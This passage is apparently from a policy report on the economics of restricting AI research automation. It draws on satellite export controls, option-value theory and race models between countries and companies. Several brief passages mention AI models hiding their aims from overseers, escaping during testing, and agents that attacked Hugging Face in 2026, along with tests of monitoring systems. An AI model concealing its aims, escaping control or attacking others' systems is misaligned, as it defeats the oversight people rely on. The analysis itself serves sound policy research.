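In March 1999, after allegations that American companies had helped China's missile programme, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as munitions. Exports then fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which required many more licences. The controls lasted until November 2014.

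American satellite makers lost market share soon afterwards. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) reports that their share of world manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. The Space Review reports a fall from 83% to 50%, and the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reports a fall of 30 percentage points, to 45%, in 2000 alone. The figures evidently measure different things, but all show a steep decline.

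Estimates of lost sales vary even more. Hoffner describes a government survey whose 202 respondents blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales in 2003–2006, about 1% of the industry's revenue. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put the cost to satellite makers at $20.8 billion over 1999–2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA: U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs*. Companies that wanted looser rules supplied much of this evidence, and the Space Foundation's *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry* (2019) cautions that much of the past evidence was anecdotal.

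Many people expected the loss to be permanent. William Reinsch, a former head of US export administration, called it "market share that is permanently lost" in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). The reason given was hysteresis, since foreign firms that could not easily buy American components had learned to make their own, including the star trackers that satellites use to determine their orientation. "Everyone has learned," one industry figure complained in Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008).

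But by 2013, with the controls still in force, the American share had risen to 69%, higher than before they began. Hoffner also doubts that the controls caused most of the earlier fall. The telecommunications bubble had burst, and the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar had gone bankrupt. Europe and China had military and economic reasons to build up their own industries. The French company that marketed "ITAR-free" satellites had abandoned them by 2013, and investigators found that its most profitable model had contained controlled American parts all along.

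Timing is also a problem, because the industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the order. Most satellites launched in 2000 were therefore ordered before the controls existed, so the controls can hardly have caused a fall in launch revenue that year. The 2013 figure likewise reflects orders from around 2010 or earlier, when the controls had been in force for a decade, which makes the recovery more impressive.

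The recovery shows that a loss can look permanent to well-informed people for a decade and then reverse. The controls may still have done harm, since the American share might have been even higher without them. Foreign component makers may also have kept customers they won in those years, even as American companies regained the market for whole satellites.

### Would AI researchers and investors leave?

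There is little direct evidence about AI, and no one seems to have measured how many AI researchers move abroad because of regulation. Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, said in 2010 that foreign satellite makers were attracting some of the best American scientists and engineers. But when the government surveyed the industry a few years later, only 23 companies, or 1.9% of respondents, said that export rules had caused them to move production or research abroad, while 10.1% had changed their research spending. This suggests that companies usually adjust their work before they move, though a ban on their main activity would give them a stronger reason to leave.

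Many AI researchers also want the means to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* now has 1,386 signatures, all from employees of frontier AI companies. People who think the work is dangerous are less likely to emigrate to do it faster. But the letter asks for an international effort, and one signatory commented that only an international effort would work. Support for shared limits is weak evidence about how staff would respond to limits in one country alone.

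Rebuilding a team may take more than hiring the same number of people. A researcher who spends a year on other work at the same company can return to the old project in a week, but one who has moved their family to Singapore may not come back. The permanent loss therefore depends on whether companies keep their staff during a restriction, for example by moving them to safety research.

The evidence on capital is mostly about share prices. As the first section noted, AI stocks fell after industry leaders called for a slowdown in September. But *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading in November on the news of its 14-day waiting period and its training delay. One morning's trading is little evidence of how investors would respond to a binding law. Share prices also reflect expected profits, which a restriction could raise for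 established companies if it made it harder for new ones to compete, and they don't show where companies will build data centres.

In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, warned in a letter that premature restrictions on open-weight models would push innovation offshore. The companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, and their letter was about releasing models rather than using them in research.

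Dixit's thresholds suggest which restrictions would do the most lasting harm to investment. Because the cost of building a data centre is sunk, its owner will keep running it as long as revenue stays above the exit threshold. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares of computing power, and even its proposed pause, would protect much of that revenue by letting companies keep selling access to existing models. A rule that left chips idle would be far more likely to close facilities for good. Plans for new data centres are more vulnerable, because investors who have not yet spent the money can build elsewhere or not at all.

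### Temporary rules that stay

Everything so far assumes that the government lifts the restriction when it is no longer needed. The satellite controls are a reason to doubt this. In December 2000, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that some of the controls' staunchest supporters conceded that Congress might have gone too far, and that lawmakers were considering reversing some of the restrictions. The controls stayed in place for almost 14 more years. The limits on stem-cell funding lasted seven and a half years, although American scientists opposed them from the start.

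There are good reasons to expect this. An official who lifts a safety rule will take the blame for the next accident, while nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from lifting it sooner. Companies that have already paid to comply may also want their competitors to bear the same cost. But two long-lived rules do not show how often temporary rules persist. People remember the ones that lasted, and both of these stayed in force until the government acted to end them. For AI, pressure from China would push toward lifting restrictions, and the AI Futures Project expects that domestic regulation would have "a fairly limited shelf-life anyway".

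Even a modest chance that a restriction will outlast its planned term matters, because the damage depends heavily on how long it lasts. If a restriction planned for six months has a one-in-five chance of lasting five years, its expected length is 1.4 years. The main danger is the five-year case, in which the restriction outlasts the year that China would need to catch up. Laws that expire automatically would reduce this risk, though they create other problems.

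### Benefits that arrive too late

If a restriction delays a cure, the resulting deaths are irreversible, whereas a lost lead can be regained. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still favours slowing down, because he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

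Suppose, as a rough illustration, that AI will eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year and that a restriction delays this by four months. About 3.3 million people would die who would otherwise have lived. In a world of about 8 billion people, that equals the expected deaths from a 0.04% chance of human extinction. Counting only people alive today, the restriction would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. For a two-year delay, the threshold would be 0.25 percentage points.

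The 10 million figure is an assumption, and the true number could be several times higher or lower. The delay in cures might also be shorter than the delay in AI research, because clinical trials take years and existing models can help with medicine. But a restriction that accomplished nothing would cause these deaths without any benefit, and most of the people who died would have had no say in it.

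The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the long-run cost of regulating AI is the products and innovations that never materialise. Nobody can count these, so they are easy to ignore or exaggerate. Cato is mainly concerned with rules that stop people from using AI across the economy. A restriction on AI research automation would leave existing models in use, so it would mostly postpone innovations rather than prevent them.

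Lives lost to delay are irrecoverable, but they add nothing to the quasi-option value of deferring a restriction, because they leave the government just as free to use what it learns next year. They accumulate month by month and stop accumulating when the government lifts the restriction, much like the yearly expenses in Pindyck's example. They are a reason to keep any restriction short and to count all of its harms. A lost lead or a closed laboratory does add to the quasi-option value, because it limits what the government can still choose after it learns more.

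## What is learned by waiting and what only by proceeding

The classic calculation of quasi-option value assumes learning by waiting, in which information arrives over time regardless of what the decision maker does. With learning by doing, information arrives only when someone develops the technology further or uses it more. If the dangers of AI research automation become visible only through further automation, a restriction would delay both the dangers and their discovery.

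### When only development brings the news

In the land example, development in the second period is equally likely to be $60 million better or $40 million worse than preservation. If the owner learns which it is regardless of what they do, the quasi-option value is $20 million.

Now suppose that nobody can learn the outcome without developing some of the land. An owner who preserves all of it knows no more in the second period than in the first, so preserving is worth only the $10 million expected from developing later. The quasi-option value is zero, and developing everything immediately is better than preserving everything if it yields any gain in the first period.

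A small trial may be better than either full development or full preservation. If developing 5% of the land reveals the outcome, the owner can develop the rest after good news, and will have spoiled only 5% after bad news. The expected second-period gain is ½ × 60 − ½ × 2 = $29 million. If the trial also brings 5% of the first-period gain from full development, full development is better than the trial only if its first-period gain is more than $20 million, the same threshold as before. Learning is still a reason not to develop everything at once, but it is now a reason to run a trial rather than preserve all the land.

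The chance to learn can even justify starting a development that would otherwise have a negative expected gain. Suppose the bad outcome is a loss of $80 million instead of $40 million. The expected gain from development is then −$10 million, so an owner with no prospect of learning would leave the land alone. If the owner would learn the outcome without developing, they should usually preserve the land until then. But if they can learn it only by developing, a 5% trial has an expected gain of ½ × 60 − ½ × 4 = $28 million, and they should start developing.

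Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, and Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, made this point independently. Freeman assumed that any development, however little, reveals everything. Under that assumption, it is never best to preserve all the land, and the owner should develop either all of it or the smallest amount possible.

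Freeman also doubted that quasi-option value was always positive. In a 1985 reply, Fisher and Hanemann argued that Freeman had confused it with the whole net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They accepted his point about learning but questioned how often it applied. A company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but people usually learn about environmental costs through separate research. Fisher and Hanemann concluded that the practical questions are whether information comes only from development and, if so, how much development it takes. Graham-Tomasi adds that people often learn more by conserving (biologists cannot study a forest that has been cut down), which strengthens the original result.

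Both kinds of learning are often possible. In Attanasi and Montesano's model (2010, *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*), the chance of learning the truth depends partly on time and partly on the share of land developed. The table below applies the model to the original land example, with a first-period gain of $5 million from full development.

| Chance of learning the outcome before the second period | Best share to develop at first |
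|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Equal to the share developed | 62.5% |
| 50%, plus half the share developed | 25% |
| 50%, whatever the owner does | 0% |

In the second row, an owner who develops a share s learns the outcome with probability s. An owner who learns it expects 30 − 20s, and one who doesn't develops everything on present expectations, which is worth $10 million on average. Adding the first-period gain of 5s gives an expected total of 10 + 25s − 20s², which is highest when s is 62.5%. The trial should be smaller when the owner can learn more by waiting.

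### If time alone reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies the classic assumption to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

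If a disaster is coming, it has a constant chance λ (lambda) of arriving each year. Nobody knows whether one is coming. As years pass without one, the probability μ (mu) that one is coming falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In the numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

A sector should adopt the new technology once

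αQ_N − Q_O > μλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ (rho) is the discount rate. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ is the damage it would do to the sector in a disaster. The left side is the extra output from adopting now. On the right, μλ is the chance of a disaster per year, η (eta) is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the bracket is the present value of what the sector would then lose.

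The sectors with the least to lose adopt first, and the others follow as the danger seems less likely. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and half the sectors using the new one would be unable to switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. No sector should adopt for roughly the first 18 years under the formula, and fewer than a third should have adopted by year 30.

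If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. One reason is that a more powerful technology would do more damage in a disaster. The other is that more of its benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay forgoes relatively little. Private firms would adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

All this assumes that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption partly as a simplification and partly because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is fully rolled out. But in their example, society grows more confident during 18 years in which no sector uses the technology. If a disaster can happen only when someone is using it, society would learn nothing in those years. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed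 up learning or increase the risk, and suggest that future work study experiments in a few sectors.

### If only use reveals the danger

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that a planner can learn whether AI is dangerous only by adopting it. The planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b, but if AI is dangerous it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner believes AI is dangerous with probability μ. If it is, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share adopted, x, so full adoption settles the question.

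If adoption is irreversible, the best first-period share is usually

x = ½ + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)],

where δ is now the value today of a dollar in the next period. A larger trial makes the planner more likely to discover a danger, but it also leaves less adoption to prevent once the news arrives. The value of learning is therefore proportional to x(1 − x), which is highest at one half. The rest of the formula raises or lowers the share depending on whether AI looks worthwhile on present beliefs.

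The following table applies the model to a technology with a benefit of 1 and possible damage of 3. Benefits and damage in the next period count for 90% as much as those in the present. Without learning, the planner should adopt the technology if the chance of danger is below one in three. Learning by waiting, which Gans calls "lab learning", is assumed to reveal a real danger half the time.

| Adoption | Chance of danger | First-period share with no learning | With learning by waiting | With learning by doing |
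|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversible | 35% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Irreversible | 30% | 100% | 0% | 59% |
| Irreversible | 35% | 0% | 0% | 46% |

When adoption is reversible, learning by doing favours faster adoption. A planner who would otherwise reject the technology should adopt it everywhere, find out whether it is dangerous, and abandon it if it is. On these figures, this is worthwhile until the chance of danger reaches about 49%. When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a pessimistic one bolder. But if the chance of danger is above about 37%, the information from a trial of any size is not worth the risk.

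Gans thinks learning by waiting works best when products behave the same way in use as in tests, as many drugs and building materials do. It works less well when the effects depend on how people respond. Researchers can test a chatbot's answers before schools use it, but they can't test how students will change their study habits over several years.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which societies have faced before and can often correct. The paper treats catastrophic harm as a worry about future systems rather than the AI available when it was written. Its case for faster adoption therefore does not extend directly to AI research automation, which is meant to produce those future systems.

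### Learning both ways: an adaptive speed limit

Waiting and further development can both reveal whether a technology is harmful, and AI companies usually learn more than regulators do. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning and the companies' advantage. In the model, a company can raise the level of a technology, which can stand for development or deployment, but never lower it. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and raising the level increases the benefit or the harm. The two kinds of learning can also interact, since a side effect may appear only after a technology has reached a certain scale and stayed there for some time.

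The company is willing to take more risk than the public would want, because it gets more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator does not know how much more risk the company would take or what the company has learned privately.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a maximum level of the technology for each date and revises future limits as it learns more. The company can choose any level up to the limit and pays no tax. To set the limit, the regulator works out how quickly it would advance the technology if it were in control and had only its own information. For example, it might allow one new generation of models this year and another only if tests go well.

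This rule has the best worst-case outcome for society. The worst case is the one in which the company has the least favourable combination of private information and appetite for risk. The company may know nothing that the regulator does not, in which case no rule could do better than having the regulator run the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee a better outcome than that.

Under the speed limit, the company's private information can only improve the result. A company that advances as fast as the limit allows is doing what the regulator would have done. If it goes more slowly, it thinks holding back is worthwhile, and a regulator more cautious than the company would agree if it had the same information.

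The rule is also time-consistent: the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later, whatever has happened. A permanent ban is not time-consistent if the regulator would want to lift it after good news, and companies would then expect it to end and plan accordingly. Other rules fail because a company can slow down on purpose to win more lenient treatment. This does not work against the speed limit, because a company that stops early reveals that a more cautious regulator would already have wanted to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when there are finitely many technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee against both unknown information and unknown preferences. Time consistency is useful for a legislature because it cannot prevent its successors from changing a law.

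Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains what can go wrong without a firm limit. It describes "weak optimism", in which a company becomes slightly more confident after each advance that does not end in disaster. Suppose the company will continue if it thinks the chance of danger is below 30%, while the public would want it below 10%. If three uneventful advances lower the company's estimate from 29% to 27%, then 25%, then 23%, the company keeps going, although the public would have rejected every advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that gradual release and learning from experience are the best way to make AI safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that, without strict regulation, a little learning can produce worse results than no learning.

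The theorem does not determine how strict the limit should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. The theorem also requires a regulator that can observe the level of the technology and can still stop further advances after bad news. Neither ability is assured for AI.

### What existing models can teach

Researchers can answer some important questions about AI research automation without building stronger models. They can plant violations in the work of existing models and count how many a company's monitoring system catches. They can test whether a safety method that worked on one generation of models also works on the next. They can also reexamine old records, which is how Anthropic found most of its 2026 security incidents. A government could learn all of this while a restriction was in force, if researchers still had access to the models and enough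 computing power.

Other questions are about abilities that existing models lack. Tests on a weaker model cannot show whether a more capable one would hide its aims from the people overseeing it, or whether shortages of chips and slow experiments will still limit progress when AI does nearly all the research.

People cannot be sure how much of what they learn from one generation of models will apply to the next. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats this as one of several unknowns and looks for rules that would not do too badly however those unknowns turn out. Gan considers when to schedule a fixed period of safety research, which can reduce a danger as well as reveal it. Postponing the research leaves earlier advances unprotected. In Gan's model, postponing is worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more productive and the early findings would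 have become outdated.

History offers some support for learning by doing. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this now seems premature, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal by building them. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People learned from the attack too, but only because they were able to recover from it.

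Some restrictions allow both kinds of learning. Under the waiting period Amodei proposed, or the AI Futures Project's similar lag, companies could train a stronger model and study it before using it for AI research. This resembles drilling an exploratory well, because people learn about the new model without immediately letting it build the next one. A complete pause on stronger models would rule this out. But training the model is already partly irreversible, since someone could steal it or it could escape during testing.

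A government also can't be sure about some harms of a restriction, such as how many researchers would move abroad, until the restriction takes effect. A short waiting period would provide some evidence while doing little harm, though staff who tolerate a 60-day delay might still leave during a two-year pause.

### When the first failure may be the last

In models of adoption, a small trial can do only limited damage. That assumption is reasonable for many uses of AI, because if one school district adopts a harmful chatbot, students elsewhere are unaffected. But a newly developed AI system can be dangerous even if only one company uses it, because it might escape or someone might steal its weights. Developing a small part of a piece of land spoils only that part, but there may be no equivalent way to develop a small part of a dangerous AI system.

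These models also assume that people can still act after bad news. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, half the affected sectors return to the old technology, and in Gans's model the planner can at least stop further adoption. If the first clear evidence of danger is a permanent loss of control, nobody can use the information, so it has no value for the decision.

In the land example, the larger the possible loss, the lower the chance of triggering it must be for a trial to be worthwhile. Suppose that a trial brings $60 million if the technology is safe, and that the technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If it is dangerous, the trial either reveals this without causing harm or triggers the full loss. When the full loss is $80 million, the trial is worthwhile as long as a dangerous technology has less than a 75% chance of triggering it. When the loss is $10 billion, that chance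 must be below 0.6%.

Learning by doing is therefore much safer if small failures come before large ones. The incidents of 2026 fit that pattern, since they exposed dangerous behaviour while the damage was still small. A hidden danger might give no such warning. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, and it then runs for a year without incident. Their estimate should fall to about 9% if a dangerous system would have had a 60% chance of causing an incident in that time, but only to just over 19% if the chance was 5%. A model that conceals its aims would be closer to the second case, so a quiet year would be little reassurance.

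*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies the same problem for machines such as self-driving cars, where better driving afterwards cannot make up for a fatal crash. Its algorithm tries actions to learn from them only when it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, and otherwise does nothing. In practice, this limits it to learning in situations similar enough to those it has already seen.

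The equivalent for AI development would be to advance in steps small enough for tests of one model to be a reliable guide to the next. Nobody yet knows how small those steps would have to be. Unrestricted automation also tends to make the steps larger, because the models improve more between tests.

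## When a rival can move first

The calculations so far assume that an opportunity will still be there after a delay. In the land example, an owner who preserves the land and then learns the outcome can expect $30 million, while one who develops at once can expect $15 million if the first-period gain is $5 million. Suppose a rival might seize the land in the meantime. Preserving it then pays off only if the rival stays away, so the owner should develop at once if the chance of losing the land is above 50%.

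Postponing is worth even less if the rival can cause the harm the owner wants to avoid. Suppose the $40 million loss would come from a flood that hits the owner no matter who develops the land. An owner who postpones and loses the land gains nothing in the good case and still suffers the flood in the bad one, for an average loss of $20 million. Developing at once is then better if the chance of losing the land is above 30%.

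If a country restricts AI research automation on its own, a rival country might build the most powerful systems first. If those systems escaped human control, the harm would reach both countries.

### Rivals that hold back

In economics, preemption means acting early to keep a rival from moving first. In the standard models from the 1980s, each firm tries to enter a market slightly before the other, until entering first is worth no more than entering second. Competition can therefore eliminate all the value of waiting.

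Uncertainty, by contrast, favours waiting. In *Strategic delay in a real options model of R&D competition* (2002), Weeds studied firms competing to develop a technology. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, summarises the result as showing that both firms may hold back, despite the danger of losing the prize, if the technology is risky and volatile enough. Weeds compared the firms to marathon runners who match each other's pace and put off the sprint.

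In such models, a firm that invests too early and fails loses only its own money, and its rival can learn from the mistake. An AI catastrophe would harm the rival too.

### A shared catastrophe that does not deter

Tan models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The country that deploys first, the leader, pays a sunk cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the other country, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D. The expected payoffs are

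Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A country is indifferent between the two roles when these payoffs are equal. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both and cancels, which leaves

(1 − S)πV − I = SπV.

If S is below one half, each country therefore wants to deploy first once V exceeds the preemption threshold

V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π].

D does not appear in this formula, so a worse catastrophe does nothing to delay deployment.

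A country without a rival would deploy only if the leader's payoff were positive, which requires V to exceed [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because countries deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. A planner who cared about both countries would add the two payoffs together and deploy only if V exceeded

V_social = [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π.

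The following table shows the three thresholds when deployment costs $100 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing.

| Cost of catastrophe to each country ($ billion) | Preemption threshold ($ billion) | Threshold without a rival ($ billion) | Planner's threshold ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 125 | 375 | 625 |
| 2,000 | 125 | 625 | 1,125 |
| 10,000 | 125 | 2,625 | 5,125 |

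Even the planner's threshold is too low if safety research is making progress, because it is the break-even point between deploying now and never deploying. A planner who could deploy later, with a higher π, should also count the value of that option, as in Traeger's rule. Tan leaves the valuation of this option to future research.

### Two remedies

Tan proposes two ways to make the countries delay. The first is a private liability, a penalty that falls only on the leader and so does not cancel. If the leader must pay X when its system proves unsafe, the preemption threshold rises to [I + (1 − π)X] / [(1 − 2S)π]. When the follower gets nothing, this threshold equals the planner's at X = 2D, because the leader then faces the losses of both countries. In the first row of the table, the penalty would have to be $2 trillion.

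Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller penalty would still delay deployment somewhat. Nobody could collect a penalty after a catastrophe that left no courts, so Tan suggests that developers deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The formula for X does not fit this version, because it applies to a penalty that is paid only when the system is unsafe. If the leader is certain to pay, the penalty needs to be only 2(1 − π)D, which is $400 billion in the first row.

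The other remedy is to share the prize. The preemption threshold equals the planner's when the follower's share is

S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D].

In the first row, the required share is 40%. Leading and following are then both worth zero at the planner's threshold, so neither country gains by deploying sooner. As D grows, the required share approaches one half. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", under which developers agree in advance to share the profits from AGI.

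Both remedies need someone to enforce them. A government can demand deposits from companies on its own territory, but no authority can fine the United States or China. If the winner gains complete dominance, as Tan assumes, nobody could make it keep a promise to share the prize.

### When the danger stops cancelling

The cancellation requires the expected loss from catastrophe to be the same whether a country leads or follows. Tan ensures this by assuming that if one country holds back, the other deploys at once and just as dangerously.

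Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability p if a country holds back, and that otherwise nobody deploys. When the follower gets no share of the prize, holding back is worth −p(1 − π)D, and the threshold for deploying becomes

V = [I + (1 − p)(1 − π)D] / π.

The threshold equals Tan's preemption threshold when p is 1 and the threshold without a rival when p is 0. Between these extremes, a larger potential catastrophe does deter, because it raises the threshold. When p is 90%, the threshold is $150 billion for a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, $375 billion for one costing $10 trillion, and $2,625 billion for one costing $100 trillion. If the potential loss is large enough, even a 10% chance that the rival will also hold back is a strong reason for restraint.

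Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons illustrates this. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive if its rival is deterred too, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

Holding back can also reduce the danger if the rival still deploys, but later. In Tan's model, the chance that the system is safe after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ measures how quickly the research progresses. If three years of research raise the chance to 80%, about six more months raise it to 85%. If a rival under less pressure would take those extra months, then for a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the threshold rises from $125 billion to about $188 billion.

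If one country is more careful than the other, the catastrophe term returns but may have the opposite effect. Suppose a country thinks its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the country's preemption threshold falls to zero, so it would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from deploying first. Tan calls this the saviour's trap. A country that thought its rival was safer would have a reason to hold back. But if each country thinks it is safer than the other, both deploy early, even though at least one is mistaken.

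Tan attributes this reasoning to several heads of AI companies, including Amodei. In the November essay, Amodei rejects part of that description, writing that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be first.

Tan's May 2026 draft also predicted that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of D. Two months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed part of their training. This is some evidence against complete cancellation. But a company whose agents break into other people's computers also risks lawsuits and lost customers. These costs fall on that company alone, so they would deter it even in Tan's model.

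### When mutual restraint can last

People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the ranking behind this argument. The best outcome for a country is racing alone, followed by neither side racing, then both racing, and then holding back while the other races.

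Some models are set up so that unilateral restraint always loses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone immediately becomes less secure. The formula has no term for catastrophe, which the paper treats as a more distant risk, so it cannot show whether a large enough catastrophe would change the decision.

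Abraham, Kavner and Moon included that risk in a 2025 study for RAND. According to Tan, they found that mutual restraint can be stable when the misalignment risk outweighs the advantage of moving first. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a coordination game, in which each side wants to do what the other does.

Suppose a country that races alone gains a lead worth 30, and its rival loses 30. Racing also risks a catastrophe. Each country's expected loss from it is c if one country races and 1.5c if both do.

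| c | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | −30 | −50 |
| 40 | −10 | 0 | −60 | −70 |
| 80 | −50 | 0 | −120 | −110 |

When c is 20, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. When c is 40, each does better by doing what it expects its rival to do, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. When c is 80, each does better by holding back, whatever its rival does.

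Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham, Kavner and Moon to the stage of the race, since they consider the choice before a race begins and Tan considers a race already under way. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that restraint can also be stable during a race. A more important difference is whether holding back makes the catastrophe less likely.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms continually choose how fast to advance, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fraction g of full speed. If the more capable firm exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β, which is smaller than α.

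If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below this amount, racing is worth more to both and lasting restraint is impossible. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. If the hazard is above this higher amount, constant racing by both is not stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. If the hazard is between the two amounts, racing and restraint are both stable. These comparisons are exact if the hazard is constant above the safety threshold. Otherwise, Fudenberg and Koh use an equivalent constant hazard.

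For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it.

The firm that is behind does not add to the hazard until it catches up, so the danger gives it no reason to slow down. In the restrained equilibrium, the leader has to let the follower catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. This would be hard for a country that values its lead for its own sake. The leader will refuse if capability is already too far ahead of safety, because it would have to pause for a long time and remain in danger throughout. A government that defers restriction could therefore lose the chance of mutual restraint.

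Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They assume that everyone knows where the safety threshold is and that staying below it carries no risk, neither of which is true of AI today.

Fudenberg and Koh's results also depend on how soon each firm can see what the other has built. When firms keep new models secret for a time, a firm that breaks an agreement can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of hazard, restraint lasts only if the secrecy is brief enough. Tan is less confident that openness always helps. Monitoring can reassure a leader whose rival is far behind, but late in a race it may show the trailing country that it is about to lose and provoke that country to deploy an unsafe system. The difference arises partly because Tan's race ends with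 a single prize, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits continuously.

### How much one company's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of restraint in a model of three competing companies, using the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each company's research adds to the total hazard, so a company that slows down makes everyone safer. But a catastrophe would also destroy its competitors' businesses, and the company ignores those losses. It therefore counts only a third of the harm its speed adds for the industry.

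A company accepts another month of delay only if the reduction in the industry's cumulative hazard, were all companies to delay, would be at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)w.

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize, and w is that prize's share of the industry's total value. If a common rule delays every company equally, no company's odds change, and the companies should jointly accept another month of delay whenever it reduces the hazard by at least r. In Gan's example, r is 0.25% a month, but competing companies require a reduction of 8.3%, 33 times as much.

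| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows alone | 0.06% for that company, 35% for the others | Differs by company | 57% |
| No reward for finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One company's restraint reduces risk only 27% as much as the common rule does. That is still a large benefit, whereas in Tan's model the benefit is completely cancelled.

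These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would devote half their computing power to research, so the model is not evidence that competition explains the speed of real companies. As in the earlier example of state and step hazard, slowing down reduces the risk only if safety research continues in the meantime.

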